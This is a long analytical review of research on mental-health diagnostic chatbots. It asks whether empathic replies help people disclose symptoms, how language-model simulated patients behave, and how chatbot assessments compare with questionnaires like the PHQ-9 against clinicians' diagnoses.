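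Chen and colleagues describe the psychiatrists' behaviour as an upper bound for their chatbots. That behaviour is a reasonable guide to skilled interviewing, but the psychiatrists interviewed simulated patients while the chatbots interviewed people, and the team did not report how accurate the psychiatrists' diagnoses were. The comparison therefore can't show that less sympathy and more checking would improve diagnoses.

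### What a decisive repeat would need

In the 2023 study, removing the empathy instructions also changed the number of questions per message and the topics covered, so even a clear difference in accuracy could have had several causes. A repeat could vary only the emotional support by using one component to choose the questions in every version and another to add the support or leave it out. The support would need to depend on what the person says, and a further version with stock phrases would show whether repetition was the problem.

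The reference standard should be a semi-structured interview by a clinician who does not know the chatbot's conclusion. The participants should include people seeking help for the first time, who have more to hide than volunteers recruited through advertisements. They should also include people with bipolar disorder or a recent bereavement, whom a symptom count would misclassify.

It would also take many more people. If the true accuracies were 36% and 18%, a study would need about 95 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect an improvement from 80% to 85%, which is a more realistic hope for a modern chatbot, it would need about 900 per version. Having everyone talk to both versions could reduce these numbers, but people would have already rehearsed their answers by the second interview.

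Recent work comes closer to this standard in some respects. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists acted as patients in 60 interviews with a specially trained chatbot and 60 with the ordinary model it was based on, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Independent psychiatrists preferred the trained chatbot's diagnostic reasoning. The comparison did not isolate emotional support, and psychiatrists acting as patients have no shame to overcome, but the paired design and independent judges would suit a repeat of the empathy experiment.

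Rare errors are also hard to measure. The trained chatbot invented clinical details in one of its 60 interviews and the ordinary model in five of its 60, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Rapport was difficult to measure too. The researchers used a standard questionnaire on the working relationship between therapist and client. The psychiatrists who played the patients marked it as entirely inapplicable after 50 of the 120 interviews, because many of its questions are about agreement on the goals and tasks of continuing therapy. A repeat of the 2023 experiment would need a measure of rapport that suits a single conversation.

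## Do people tell a supportive chatbot more?

Chen and colleagues measured volunteers' willingness to talk by the length of their replies, and the chatbot without empathy instructions drew the longest ones. However, reply length is a poor guide to whether a patient has revealed the information needed for a diagnosis.

Researchers usually measure how much people tell a chatbot or how sensitive it is. They seldom measure whether it is true, because they would need another source of information about the person. A man who has begun to think about suicide might write ten paragraphs about his job and mention that he now drinks in the mornings, which would increase both the amount and the sensitivity of what he discloses, but still answer "no" when the chatbot asks about suicide.

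The man might open up because he thinks no human is watching, because nobody can link the answers to his name, or because the chatbot's replies make him feel understood. An anonymous online form would also give him the first two reasons, so only the third would support the 2023 argument that a diagnostic chatbot needs to offer emotional support.

### Believing that no human is watching

People told computers embarrassing things long before computers could reply with sympathy. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a meta-analysis in which people disclosed more to computers than in traditional assessments, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour. It also cites a 1973 study in which people answered questions about suicidal thoughts more honestly on a computer than in a traditional assessment.

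Gratch and colleagues tested whether merely believing that a human is watching makes people more guarded. They recruited 239 adults through online advertisements, and each talked to a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked about sleep and other symptoms. She nodded, asked follow-up questions and made remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that." The researchers told some participants that a computer program controlled her, and told the others that a person in another room could see and hear them and was choosing her responses. In both groups, a person actually controlled her in some interviews and a program controlled her in the rest.

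Everyone sat alone, heard that the system preserved their anonymity and met the same sympathetic interviewer, so the two groups differed only in whether they thought someone was watching. Those who believed they were talking to a program reported less fear that the interviewer would think badly of them (16.5 against 18.6 points). They also scored lower on a scale of unrealistically flattering self-description (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a person actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either score. One participant who had heard about the people in the other room complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

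The effects were modest, at about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations when calculated from the published test statistics, although the paper reports 0.75 for the first. The analysis left out at least 94 of the 239 participants. By subtraction, about 64 of these had finished the interview with the wrong belief about who controlled it. The interview itself may have changed their minds, so excluding them could have made the groups less comparable.

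Both scores came from questionnaires that participants filled in afterwards, so they measure how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed, as Gratch and colleagues acknowledge. A longer journal version of the experiment added some observations of behaviour. According to Hatmaker, in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, people who believed they were talking to a computer showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. These observations come closer to measuring disclosure itself, but "more honest" in the headline is an overstatement, since nobody checked what the participants said.

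A diagnostic chatbot may lose this advantage if it passes its results to a doctor. But a survey technique that Gratch and colleagues describe gives some reason for optimism. The interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on paper and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know that somebody will eventually read the answer. This seems to be because nobody judges the answer as they give it.

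### Anonymity and rapport among soldiers

After a deployment, American soldiers fill in a health form that becomes part of their military record. They may hide symptoms on it for fear that a positive result will affect later postings or security clearances. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) compared what soldiers reported on this form with what they told a virtual interviewer like the one above.

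The form has three yes/no questions about core symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. In the first study, 24 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan answered these questions on the official form, on an anonymous version, and in conversation with the virtual interviewer. The interviewer began with small talk, and it asked follow-up questions, made sympathetic remarks and nodded throughout. Two coders classified each spoken answer as a yes or a no. In the second study, 126 current and former service members completed only the anonymous form and the interview. The table shows the average number of symptoms reported, out of three.

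| Participants | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: 24 National Guard members | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Second study: all 126 | – | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| The 64 with lower scores on a PTSD checklist | – | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| The 62 with higher scores | – | 1.95 | 1.92 |

The 24 soldiers in the first study reported a total of six symptoms on the official form, eight on the anonymous form and 19 to the interviewer. The difference between the two forms could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66), so anonymity alone had no clear effect. Lucas and colleagues cite a much larger study in which soldiers who answered anonymously reported two to four times as many symptoms as the official forms showed. But those soldiers had volunteered for the anonymous survey, and they were compared with everyone who had filled in the official form.

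The anonymous form and the interview protected the soldiers' identity equally, so Lucas and colleagues attribute the interviewer's advantage to rapport. Differences in wording could also explain part of it. The form in the first study asked whether the person was "constantly on guard, watchful, or easily startled", while the interviewer asked about any recent times they had felt jumpy. Many people could recall such a time without being constantly on guard. In the second study, the form used the interviewer's wording too. The difference in symptoms reported to the interviewer and on the form fell from 0.46 to 0.16 and was no longer significant (p = 0.08), although the participants were also a different kind of group.

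Lucas and colleagues acknowledge two other possible explanations. Everyone completed the anonymous form before the interview, so they had longer to remember things by the time the interviewer asked. The interviewer's questions were also open, so someone who had clicked "no" on the form might describe an incident aloud that the coders counted as a symptom. The interview combined sympathy with small talk, open questions and follow-up questions, and any of these could have drawn out more symptoms.

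The whole gain in the second study came from people who had scored lower on the PTSD checklist before the interview. Lucas and colleagues suggest that virtual interviewers could detect people whom questionnaires miss. The results are consistent with some of these people having hidden symptoms, but also with the interview having encouraged people with ordinary worries to describe them as symptoms. The study counted the sensitive things people admitted, and without a clinician's assessment it can't show which answers were true.

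### Socially desirable answers

A chatbot that listens better may also make people more careful about what they admit. People tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding, and they do so more when they feel that someone is forming an opinion of them. In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) tested whether people also do this more with a chatbot that seems more human.

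Their 165 participants were students at an American university. The team randomly assigned them to a face-to-face interview, an online form or one of four chatbots. All six versions asked two questions about drinking, a sensitive subject for students, and two less sensitive questions about diet and exercise. The chatbots began with small talk. Two of them responded to what the student had said, for example by replying "Water sports are fun" to someone who liked swimming. The other two asked the same follow-up question whatever the student said. One chatbot of each type had an animated face.

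| Average answer | Face to face | Online form | Chatbot with generic replies | Chatbot with relevant replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks in a typical week | 3.7 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Days drunk in the past 30 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Servings of fruit and vegetables yesterday | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Days of exercise in the past week | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The more responsive chatbots drew fewer admissions of drunkenness, even though all four asked about drinking in the same words and differed in responsiveness only by a few lines of small talk. The published p-value of 0.019 comes from a test for differences in the expected direction only, and a test for differences in either direction would give about 0.04. The gap in weekly drinks was not significant on either test.

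Giving the chatbot a face had no significant effect. Relevant replies lowered the combined score for the two drinking questions by about 0.8 standard deviations when the chatbot had no face and by about 0.2 when it had one. The experiment was too small to show that the face caused this difference, but the text-only chatbots more closely resemble the diagnostic chatbots described earlier.

Students reported the least drinking to the human interviewer. He had instructions to stay neutral and react as little as possible, so the result does not show how students would have answered a supportive clinician.

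Schuetzler and colleagues had no independent record of how much anyone drank. Because they had assigned students at random, they assumed that the groups drank about equally and took lower answers to be less honest. But students can also exaggerate their drinking. Those who talked to a chatbot with generic replies reported 4.2 drunk days, against 2.5 on the online form, and some may not have taken the questions seriously when the program plainly wasn't responding to what they said. Schuetzler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these students exaggerated, told the truth or still admitted too little. *The Influence of Conversational Agents on Socially Desirable Responding* (Schuetzler, Grimes and colleagues, 2018) reports the same result from what appears to be the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

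Still, the finding conflicts with a claim that many papers treat as settled. For example, the background section of *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies to support the view that human-like cues and empathetic replies increase disclosure, even among people who usually guard their privacy.

The topic of the questions may explain why the soldiers and the students reacted differently. A soldier who admits to nightmares can expect sympathy, while a student who admits to getting drunk every week may expect disapproval. An interview about depression covers both kinds of topic, so an attentive listener may make it easier for a patient to mention poor sleep but harder to admit to heavy drinking or neglecting a child. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of topic, so this is only a guess.

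People may also be more open in text than with a talking face. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people gave more socially desirable answers the longer they dealt with a virtual human, while those who used a text-based system gave fewer over time. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises a randomised trial in which users disclosed more about themselves by text than in any other mode of conversation.

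### Changing only the supportive replies

None of these experiments varied emotional support alone in a diagnostic interview. The 2023 study was designed to, but removing the empathy instructions also changed how many questions the chatbot asked.

Some earlier experiments did vary how virtual humans listened. In those cited by Lucas and colleagues, a virtual interviewer nodded and murmured "mhm" either at suitable moments or at random. The well-timed version created more rapport, and they report that interviewers that respond this way can also prompt disclosure. These findings support the first two claims in the case for emotional support, but they concern attentive listening rather than comfort, and a text chatbot can't nod.

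*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2020 papers by Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. This technique differs from support because the chatbot has to invent those feelings, whereas it can tell the exhausted woman that her spring sounds very hard without inventing anything. Fuller answers to a chatbot that talks about itself would therefore not show that sympathy works.

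*MATE*, the study of young Koreans and GPT-4o, used a similar exchange. Participants worked through 33 questions that grew steadily more personal, and the model answered at the same depth each time. The team measured how participants felt about the relationship but not how much they revealed, although the design would have suited a study of disclosure.

The evidence is much better on whether chatbots' replies seem empathic. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that compared ratings of replies from chatbots and health professionals. AusDoc's *We've built a system where AI provides the empathy* points out that the replies were written, so chatbots avoided any problems with tone of voice or body language. Rating a reply doesn't involve disclosing anything to whoever wrote it, so the review can't show whether patients would say more.

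A patient may also find the same words less comforting when they come from a machine. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent experiments, concludes that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but give lower ratings when they believe an AI wrote it. This complicates the 2023 argument, because Gratch and colleagues' participants were less afraid of judgement when they believed they were talking to a program, and that belief also seems to weaken the effect of sympathy. A chatbot openly presented as a program may therefore gain more from privacy than from warmth.

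### Language models as interviewers

Designers have mostly borrowed their methods from research on how people talk to each other. *How does a virtual human earn your trust* (2022) lists listening, humour, empathy and mimicry among these methods, but warns that they may affect people differently when a virtual human uses them. Recent work on large language models suggests that understanding matters more than sympathy.

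Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had used AI chatbots and felt that they showed empathy. Most participants thought a chatbot could not share their feelings or care about them, but they still described telling chatbots highly sensitive things. They said they did so because the chatbots understood their situation in depth and were helpful. The researchers studied this mainly as a privacy risk. It also suggests that, in a diagnostic interview, showing a correct grasp of the problem may encourage more disclosure than expressing concern. But the researchers chose people who already saw chatbots as empathic, and relied on participants' memories rather than analysing the conversations.

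In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice version of GPT-4o interview 15 university students about their use of AI tools, and a human researcher then asked each student about the experience. Of the model's 428 turns, 34% only acknowledged or restated what the student had said, and 5% asked for more detail or an example. The model was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 29% of the turns that contained a question contained several, and students often answered only the first.

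The students' answers were about as long with the model as with the researcher (a median of 18.4 and 18.6 words). But several accounts linked the lower social pressure with shallower answers, which word counts alone would not reveal. Feeling less watched can make it easier for people to admit something, but it can also make them feel less obliged to explain themselves. The human conversation came second and had a different subject, so Zhang and colleagues did not use it as a control, and the similar lengths can't show that the model interviewed as well as a person.

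The students felt the model was listening when it paraphrased something specific they had said, but not when it offered a stock pleasantry. That fits the complaint about "I understand your feelings" in the 2023 study. Paraphrasing also lets the person correct a misunderstanding, so it could improve a diagnosis even if it doesn't lead them to confide more. If a patient says she is exhausted and the chatbot replies that she seems to be sleeping badly, she can explain that she sleeps ten hours a night and still can't get up.

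Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which chatbots got more informative answers to open questions than web forms did, and language models interviewed people at a much lower cost than human interviewers and got comparable answers. These results are encouraging for research surveys, but the hardest part of a psychiatric interview remains untested, because students talking about their use of AI tools have much less to hide than a patient who is thinking about suicide.

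## Can simulated patients show whether support helps?

A chatbot that handles a suicidal patient badly could do harm, so developers usually test a new diagnostic chatbot on simulated patients first. A simulated patient is a language model instructed to answer as a person with a given history. It can go through the same interview with any number of chatbots, and the developers know the correct diagnosis because they supplied it. These features make simulated patients useful for testing how well a chatbot gathers symptoms. Emotional support is harder to test this way because it is meant to overcome shame and mistrust, which a simulated patient shows only if its instructions or training produce them.

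### From a clinical record to a patient

Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, describe a detailed method called PsyCPG. It starts from an anonymised health record and the ICD-11 diagnosis that a psychiatrist gave. A language model then builds a profile in Persian:

1. A program draws five personality scores without looking at the diagnosis, and the model describes how such a person would talk and cooperate.
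2. The model picks a few social and cultural details from a catalogue that a psychologist wrote, such as how far the family gets involved.
3. It notes any risk of suicide, violence or abuse, but only if the record mentions one.
4. It writes the patient's story. It may add feelings and effects on daily life that fit the diagnosis, but no new episodes or severe symptoms.
5. A separate check compares the story with the record and breaks it into a list of facts, each with a tag for when the patient may reveal it.

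Of 320 cases, 212 passed the checks. The checks removed 40 of the 76 mood disorder cases but only 2 of the 40 cases of obsessive-compulsive and related disorders, so depression is probably under-represented in the final collection.

There are four tags. The woman from the earlier examples might have these facts in her profile:

| When the patient reveals it | Example |
|---|---|
| Volunteers it | She has been exhausted since the spring |
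| When the topic arises | She has stopped seeing friends |
| Only when asked directly | Two years ago she hardly slept for a week and felt wonderful |
| Withholds it at first | She thinks about dying |

The simulated patients may volunteer only 404 of the 2,480 facts in the 212 profiles, so an interviewer has to draw out the rest. A chatbot can find the possible manic episode just by asking the right question. Emotional support might help it learn about the thoughts of dying, but the tags don't measure trust, and the language model playing the patient determines when a withheld fact is revealed.

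To validate the method, two psychologists interviewed two versions of each of 30 simulated patients. One version used a PsyCPG profile, and the other was the same model given the raw case and told to play the patient. The psychologists did not know which version they were interviewing, and neither met both versions of the same case.

| 30 interviews with each version | Raw case | PsyCPG |
|---|---|---|
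| Average quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.83 | 4.50 |
| Interviews with excessive disclosure | 11 | 3 |
| Interviews with artificial or clinician-like language | 12 | 2 |
| Interviewer's first diagnosis was the intended one | 24 | 29 |

The gain in quality is fairly convincing, although only one psychologist rated each interview and the rating form was new. The gain in diagnosis could be due to chance (p = 0.063). It could also mean that PsyCPG patients are easier to diagnose than real ones, because the model that writes the story knows the diagnosis and can add experiences that fit it. In the 2001 study of hospital patients, even the SCID matched the final diagnosis in 86% of cases, while the psychologists identified 97% of the PsyCPG patients in at most 16 exchanges.

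### Patients who help too much

Simulated patients were already disclosing too much in 2023, when Chen and colleagues built patient chatbots alongside their diagnostic ones. They based the patient chatbots on symptom lists drawn from the volunteers' conversations. Psychiatrists found the first version too calm and polite. It described its symptoms in language close to the DSM's and readily gave details, unlike the vague and reluctant patients the psychiatrists knew.

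The team then told the chatbot to be vague and colloquial, to have mood swings and to resist doctors. It complied for a few turns and then drifted back, so the team attached a hidden reminder to each new message from the doctor. Eleven psychiatrists rated the new version somewhat more realistic, at 2.21 out of 4 compared with 1.93. But the share of symptoms it reported that were outside its profile rose from 15.1% to 18.4%, and the share of symptoms in its profile that it never mentioned rose from 9.1% to 12.3%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions about style made the model lose track of its symptoms. An interviewer who accurately reports what such a patient said can therefore be marked wrong because of the patient's mistake.

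The reluctance was also the same for everyone. The prompt told the chatbot to resist doctors but didn't describe anything a doctor could do to make it less reluctant.

In *PSYCHE*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) say they think language models make poor patients because their training rewards direct, helpful answers. For each simulated patient, they generate a profile, then a life history, then instructions on behaviour taken from the mental status examination, a psychiatrist's record of how a patient looks, speaks and thinks. Ten psychiatrists interviewed simulated patients with seven disorders and judged whether each element matched its specification. On average, they judged that 93% did.

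All ten psychiatrists found that the simulated patient with bipolar disorder did not convey the high risk of homicide in its profile, probably because the underlying model, GPT-4o, would not express it. Half of them doubted the level of insight in the simulated patients with obsessive-compulsive and post-traumatic stress disorder. The 93% figure measures how well the simulated patients followed a specification written by a language model, not how closely they resembled real patients.

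PSYCHE scores an interviewing chatbot by comparing its final report with the simulated patient's profile. Suicide risk and other impulsive behaviour count most, so a chatbot that doesn't ask about them cannot score well. Across 20 interviews, the automatic score correlated with a psychiatrist's (r = 0.85), although both used the same weights. Emotional support does not count directly toward the score.

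### Do simulated patients answer like real people?

Clinicians usually judge a simulated patient by whether one conversation seems plausible, but one conversation cannot show whether a group of simulated patients is too uniform. *The Average Patient* (2026) tested for uniformity with questionnaires. People with the same total score can have quite different symptoms, so the researchers compared simulated answers only with those of real people who had the same total. For the PHQ-9, the real answers came from 41,714 American adults in a national health survey. The researchers gave each of 17 language models a one-line description of how severe the simulated patient's depression was and had it fill in the form repeatedly.

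Among answer sheets with totals from 15 to 24, at least 99% of the models' sheets included all of the first eight symptoms, compared with roughly half of real people's. Two real people's sheets also differed from each other 3 to 9 times as much as two sheets from the same model did.

The models seem to choose one level of severity and apply it to nearly every symptom. Models told that they were moderately depressed had a median total of 17, close to the 18 points given by answering "more than half the days" nine times. The moderate range ends at 14. Models told that their depression was mild had a median of 12, which is in the moderate range.

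People who fake an illness do not do this. In a separate study that the paper reanalysed, students pretended to have been injured so they could get a tuition discount. On a questionnaire about post-traumatic stress, they answered "not at all" about 0.9 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. No model playing an injured student gave that answer more than 0.37 times as often as the genuinely injured students.

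The interviews showed the same uniformity. When the researchers interviewed simulated patients that had been given only a severity level, raters found all eight symptoms in at least 97.5% of the conversations. A chatbot that reported every symptom as present would have done as well as one that based its report on the patient's answers. This is a serious gap in a test of diagnosis, because an interviewer also has to notice which symptoms are absent.

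Giving each model a real person's answers as private background helped a lot. On average, these simulated patients lacked about 19% of the eight symptoms. The assessment program correctly identified 96–98% of the symptoms as present or absent, compared with 81% for a program that always answered "present". It also placed 42–61% of these patients in the correct severity band, compared with 20–26% of patients given only a severity level. PsyCPG also starts from individual records, which may protect it from much of the problem, but its validation did not compare its patients' symptoms with those of real people.

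In 2026, eRisk, a yearly contest on detecting health risks from online text, released 20 simulated people with different levels of depression. According to eRisk's *Call for Participation*, systems had to estimate how depressed each one was and identify its active symptoms. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) describes the entry that came second of 21 teams on the main measure. The rules forbade direct questions about depression, so the team's chatbot asked about sleep, energy and hobbies, and a second model estimated the score on the Beck Depression Inventory.

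Their best run judged overall severity much better than it identified symptoms. Its scores were off by about 6 points out of 63 on average, and it chose the right severity band for 11 of the 20 personas, but it identified fewer than one in five of the key symptoms. Even the run that came first on the main measure identified only 30%.

One persona had a true score of 6, which means minimal depression, but the team's two systems rated it 28 and 20. Gong and Guecha attribute the gap to personas that deflect questions. However, deflection would normally make a person seem less depressed, so it is at least as likely that personas tend to agree when asked about symptoms. Another persona denied being hard on itself in one session and said the opposite in the next.

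The contest could not show whether support helped. Gong and Guecha told their interviewer to be warm and to validate feelings, but they had no version without those instructions. Some of the contest's measures also penalised long conversations, so any extra messages offering comfort would have lowered its score.

### Who decides that kindness works?

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on the exhausted woman, with and without supportive replies. If nothing in her instructions links kindness to openness, she may well tell both versions the same things, but the developer cannot conclude that real patients would do the same. If her designers wrote that kindness makes her open up, she will tell the supportive version more, but that result will only reflect their assumption.

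A few PsyCPG profiles contain such a reaction. In one, a woman who fears serious illness becomes irritable if the interviewer seems to dismiss her worries, and cooperates again after a respectful explanation. But only 24 of the 134 profiles used for testing diagnosis have any scripted difficulty like this, and the other difficulties include demands for a definite diagnosis.

Some simulators for training clinicians represent the patient's trust as a number. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive. The patient can reveal a hidden fact only when trust reaches a threshold and the conversation meets a set condition. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) gives each memory its own threshold, which is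 low for everyday symptoms such as difficulty getting out of bed and high for painful childhood memories. An interviewer could therefore count a PatientAct patient's symptoms of depression without earning much trust.

The rule in *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) is simple enough to work through. A language model scores each of the trainee's messages from 0 to 2 on three aspects of empathy and on exploration, which means inviting the patient to say more. Leaving out a small random term, each message adds this to a running total:

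0.2 × (0.15 + the three empathy scores + 3 × exploration)

The patient begins to share personal matters at a total of 4.5 and the most sensitive ones at 10. A neutral message adds 0.03, so it would take 150 of them to reach 4.5. A message with full marks for empathy and none for exploration adds 1.23, as does an open question with full marks for exploration and none for empathy. Four messages of either kind are enough to reach 4.5, so an interviewer can get this patient to share personal matters without showing any empathy.

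Twenty clinicians and trainees held 80 conversations with two such characters and with versions that had the same descriptions but no rule. Only the characters with the rule disclosed more as the conversation went on, and nearly all of the increase came from exploration.

The weights come from a statistical model of about 2,000 hours of real psychotherapy, apparently the one in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026). In that study, clients disclosed slightly more after a therapist showed empathy or explored (a standardised effect of 0.086 for each). Rapport did not predict disclosure, although a language model rated the rapport from transcripts and the clients might have rated it differently. These results from real people give some backing to the case for support, but the clients were already in therapy with a human, and building the results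 into a simulated patient adds no further evidence.

A language model may have learned from human conversations how people respond to kindness, without needing a rule. The characters without a rule showed no such response, but their instructions contained every sensitive topic from the start and did not tell them to hold back, so they had little reluctance for kindness to overcome. PatientAct offers a better comparison. When Sabour and colleagues removed its trust thresholds, human raters' scores for the pace of disclosure fell from 4.15 to 3.22 out of 5, which suggests that the model did not reproduce a natural pace unaided. Even a model that did respond to sympathy would need checking against real patients, because it could respond too strongly or too weakly.

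Another language model cannot do that checking. Removing the thresholds barely changed the scores given by GPT-5.4 as a judge (4.42 against 4.33). GPT-5.4 also gave a higher rating to a version without the steps that choose the patient's emotional reaction and form of resistance, but the human raters scored that version lower on every measure.

### What simulated patients test well

A simulated patient is a good test of anything that depends on the chatbot's questions. If the profile includes early waking, the developer can check whether the chatbot asked about it and whether the answer reached the final report. The profile can also include past mania, a recent death or a new medicine, which the patient mentions only when asked. This tests whether the chatbot looks for other explanations, a step the 2023 chatbots usually skipped. PsyCPG's collection covers 63 diagnoses, far more than a small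 study of volunteers could. PsyCPG used 81 of these patients to compare two interviewing systems, which put the intended diagnosis first in 60.5% and 51.9% of cases.

Simulation also allows a cleaner ablation than the 2023 experiment, because the same patient can meet every version of a chatbot without remembering the last interview, and a hundred repetitions are inexpensive. A developer could test whether instructions about empathy make a chatbot skip symptoms, as Chen and colleagues suspected, since that effect doesn't depend on how the patient feels. Finding out whether empathy helps an ashamed person say more requires experiments with people.

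Simulated patients with trust rules are still useful for training. Counsellors who practised with the simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) wanted more resistance and ambivalence from them, and a patient who withdraws after a dismissive remark lets trainees practise responding to resistance. A developer could use the same patient to check whether a chatbot notices an evasive answer about suicide and returns to the subject later.

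## Are conversational assessments more accurate than questionnaires?

A fair test would have the same people talk to a chatbot, fill in a questionnaire and see a clinician who knows neither result. If the chatbot's results matched the clinician's more often than the questionnaire's did, the conversation would be the more accurate assessment. Few researchers have come close to this design. Most have checked the chatbot against a questionnaire score, a diagnosis that participants reported themselves, or an expert's reading of the chatbot's own transcript.

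### Chatbots that ask the PHQ-9

The least conversational chatbots ask the items of the PHQ-9 one at a time. Dosovitsky, Kim and Bunge (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a Chatbot Version of the PHQ-9*, tested a chatbot called Tess that did this with people who had responded to Facebook advertisements about depression, loneliness and social isolation. Tess rephrased the instructions until the person said they understood, then asked each question in nearly the same words as the form. People replied with a number from 0 to 3. All but seven of the 3,902 people who agreed to take part completed the questionnaire correctly, including some over 80.

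The average score was 17.6, and 85% of participants scored 10 or more. Internal consistency, which is high when people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, was 0.90 out of a possible 1, about the same as for the paper form. The nine items therefore still worked together as a scale. This does not establish that the scores were right, because no clinician assessed the participants, and consistency could be just as high if everyone misread the instructions in the same way.

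Guo and colleagues' chatbot, HopeBot, allows more conversation. It starts with up to 20 turns of getting acquainted, then asks the nine questions and accepts typed or spoken answers in the person's own words. GPT-4o decides which of the form's four options each answer matches, and asks again if the answer is vague, such as "maybe sometimes?" An ordinary program adds up the points to avoid arithmetic errors by the language model.

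The team tested HopeBot on 132 adults in Britain and China, who filled in the questionnaire and then talked to the chatbot in the same session. The two scores were identical for 59 people and differed by 1.3 points on average. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.92. Even so, 37 people (28%) moved into a neighbouring severity band, because a difference of a point or two can cross a boundary.

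Guo and colleagues wanted the chatbot to reproduce the questionnaire's score, and it largely did. But without a clinician's assessment, nobody can tell which score was more accurate when the two differed.

The result is also weak evidence against the 2023 argument that support helps people reveal what they hide on a form. If the argument holds, people should have reported more symptoms to HopeBot, which was designed to be empathic, but the average scores differed by only 0.05 points. The evidence is weak because people had filled in the form less than an hour earlier and may have repeated their answers to be consistent. Also, 93 of the 132 had scored below 10 on the form, so many probably had little to hide. The team had excluded 59 other people, 15 of them for giving copied or empty answers, such as a single word, to the survey's open questions. The sample may therefore be missing some depressed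 people who say little.

The researchers asked 75 participants, most of whom had received different scores from the chatbot and the form, which score they trusted more. Fifty-three chose the chatbot's, 14 chose the form's, and eight trusted both equally. Participants' comments mentioned detailed guidance or helpful examples 33 times and emotional support 15 times. Some who preferred the form thought the chatbot's prompts had made them overthink. Trust is useful if it persuades someone to see a doctor, but people can't easily check which score is more accurate.

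### Fixed questions with free answers

*Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also used fixed questions, but had a psychiatrist's diagnosis for comparison. The team recruited 115 people from a psychological service centre at a Chinese university. The psychiatrist had diagnosed depression in 28 of them and found no mental disorder as the main problem in the other 87. Participants returned within 48 hours to talk to a chatbot and fill in the PHQ-9. The team varied which came first, so order effects were less of a concern than in the HopeBot study. The assistants who ran the sessions did not know the diagnoses.

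The chatbot followed a fixed series of prompts based on the seven-item Fast Screen version of the Beck Depression Inventory. For self-criticism, it asked whether people were more self-critical than before, whether they blamed themselves for their shortcomings, and whether they worried that bad events were their fault. GPT-4o then matched the answers to the statements on the Beck form and scored each item from 0 to 3. The researchers told the chatbot to be courteous but not to comment on the answers, so it offered no real emotional support.

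| | Chatbot, cut-off 3 | PHQ-9, cut-off 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed people found (of 28) | 25 | 20 |
| False alarms (of 87) | 10 | 12 |
| Kappa with the psychiatrist's diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The team chose both cut-offs because they worked best in this sample, which overstates the accuracy of both tests. The chatbot also did better on a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. If one depressed and one non-depressed participant are picked at random, the depressed one will have the higher score about 95% of the time with the chatbot and 86% with the PHQ-9, counting ties as half.

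However, the PHQ-9 did unusually badly here. Only seven of the 28 depressed people scored 9 or more, so at least 21 scored below the usual cut-off of 10. In the pooled studies, the form detects about 85% of depressed people. One likely reason for the difference is that the researchers, for safety, did not invite 12 people with severe depression. They also left out anyone whose main problem was another mental disorder, so the study did not test whether the chatbot could distinguish depression from bipolar disorder or an anxiety disorder.

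The chatbot and the form also asked different questions. None of the 115 participants completed the Beck Fast Screen on paper, so the chatbot's better result may come from Beck's questions rather than the conversation. Sixty-seven students did use both versions of the Beck form, but only to say which they preferred. They were slightly more satisfied with the chatbot, rating it 20.3 out of 25 against 19.5 for the paper form.

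Even if the result held up, the practical gain might be modest. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, the chatbot would correctly identify 89 and wrongly flag about 104 others. About 46% of its positive results would be correct, compared with 39% for the PHQ-9 at a cut-off of 10.

*Conversational assessment using artificial intelligence is as clinically useful as depression scales* (Weisenburger, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2024) is an older study that shows how easily a comparison can favour the chatbot. In it, 393 adults answered a short spoken interview by a bot and filled in a depression form. A model predicted the form's score from the interview, with an average error of 3.3 points and a correlation of 0.73 with the real scores. Where the predicted and real scores differed by a meaningful amount, clinicians chose which they preferred without knowing which was which.

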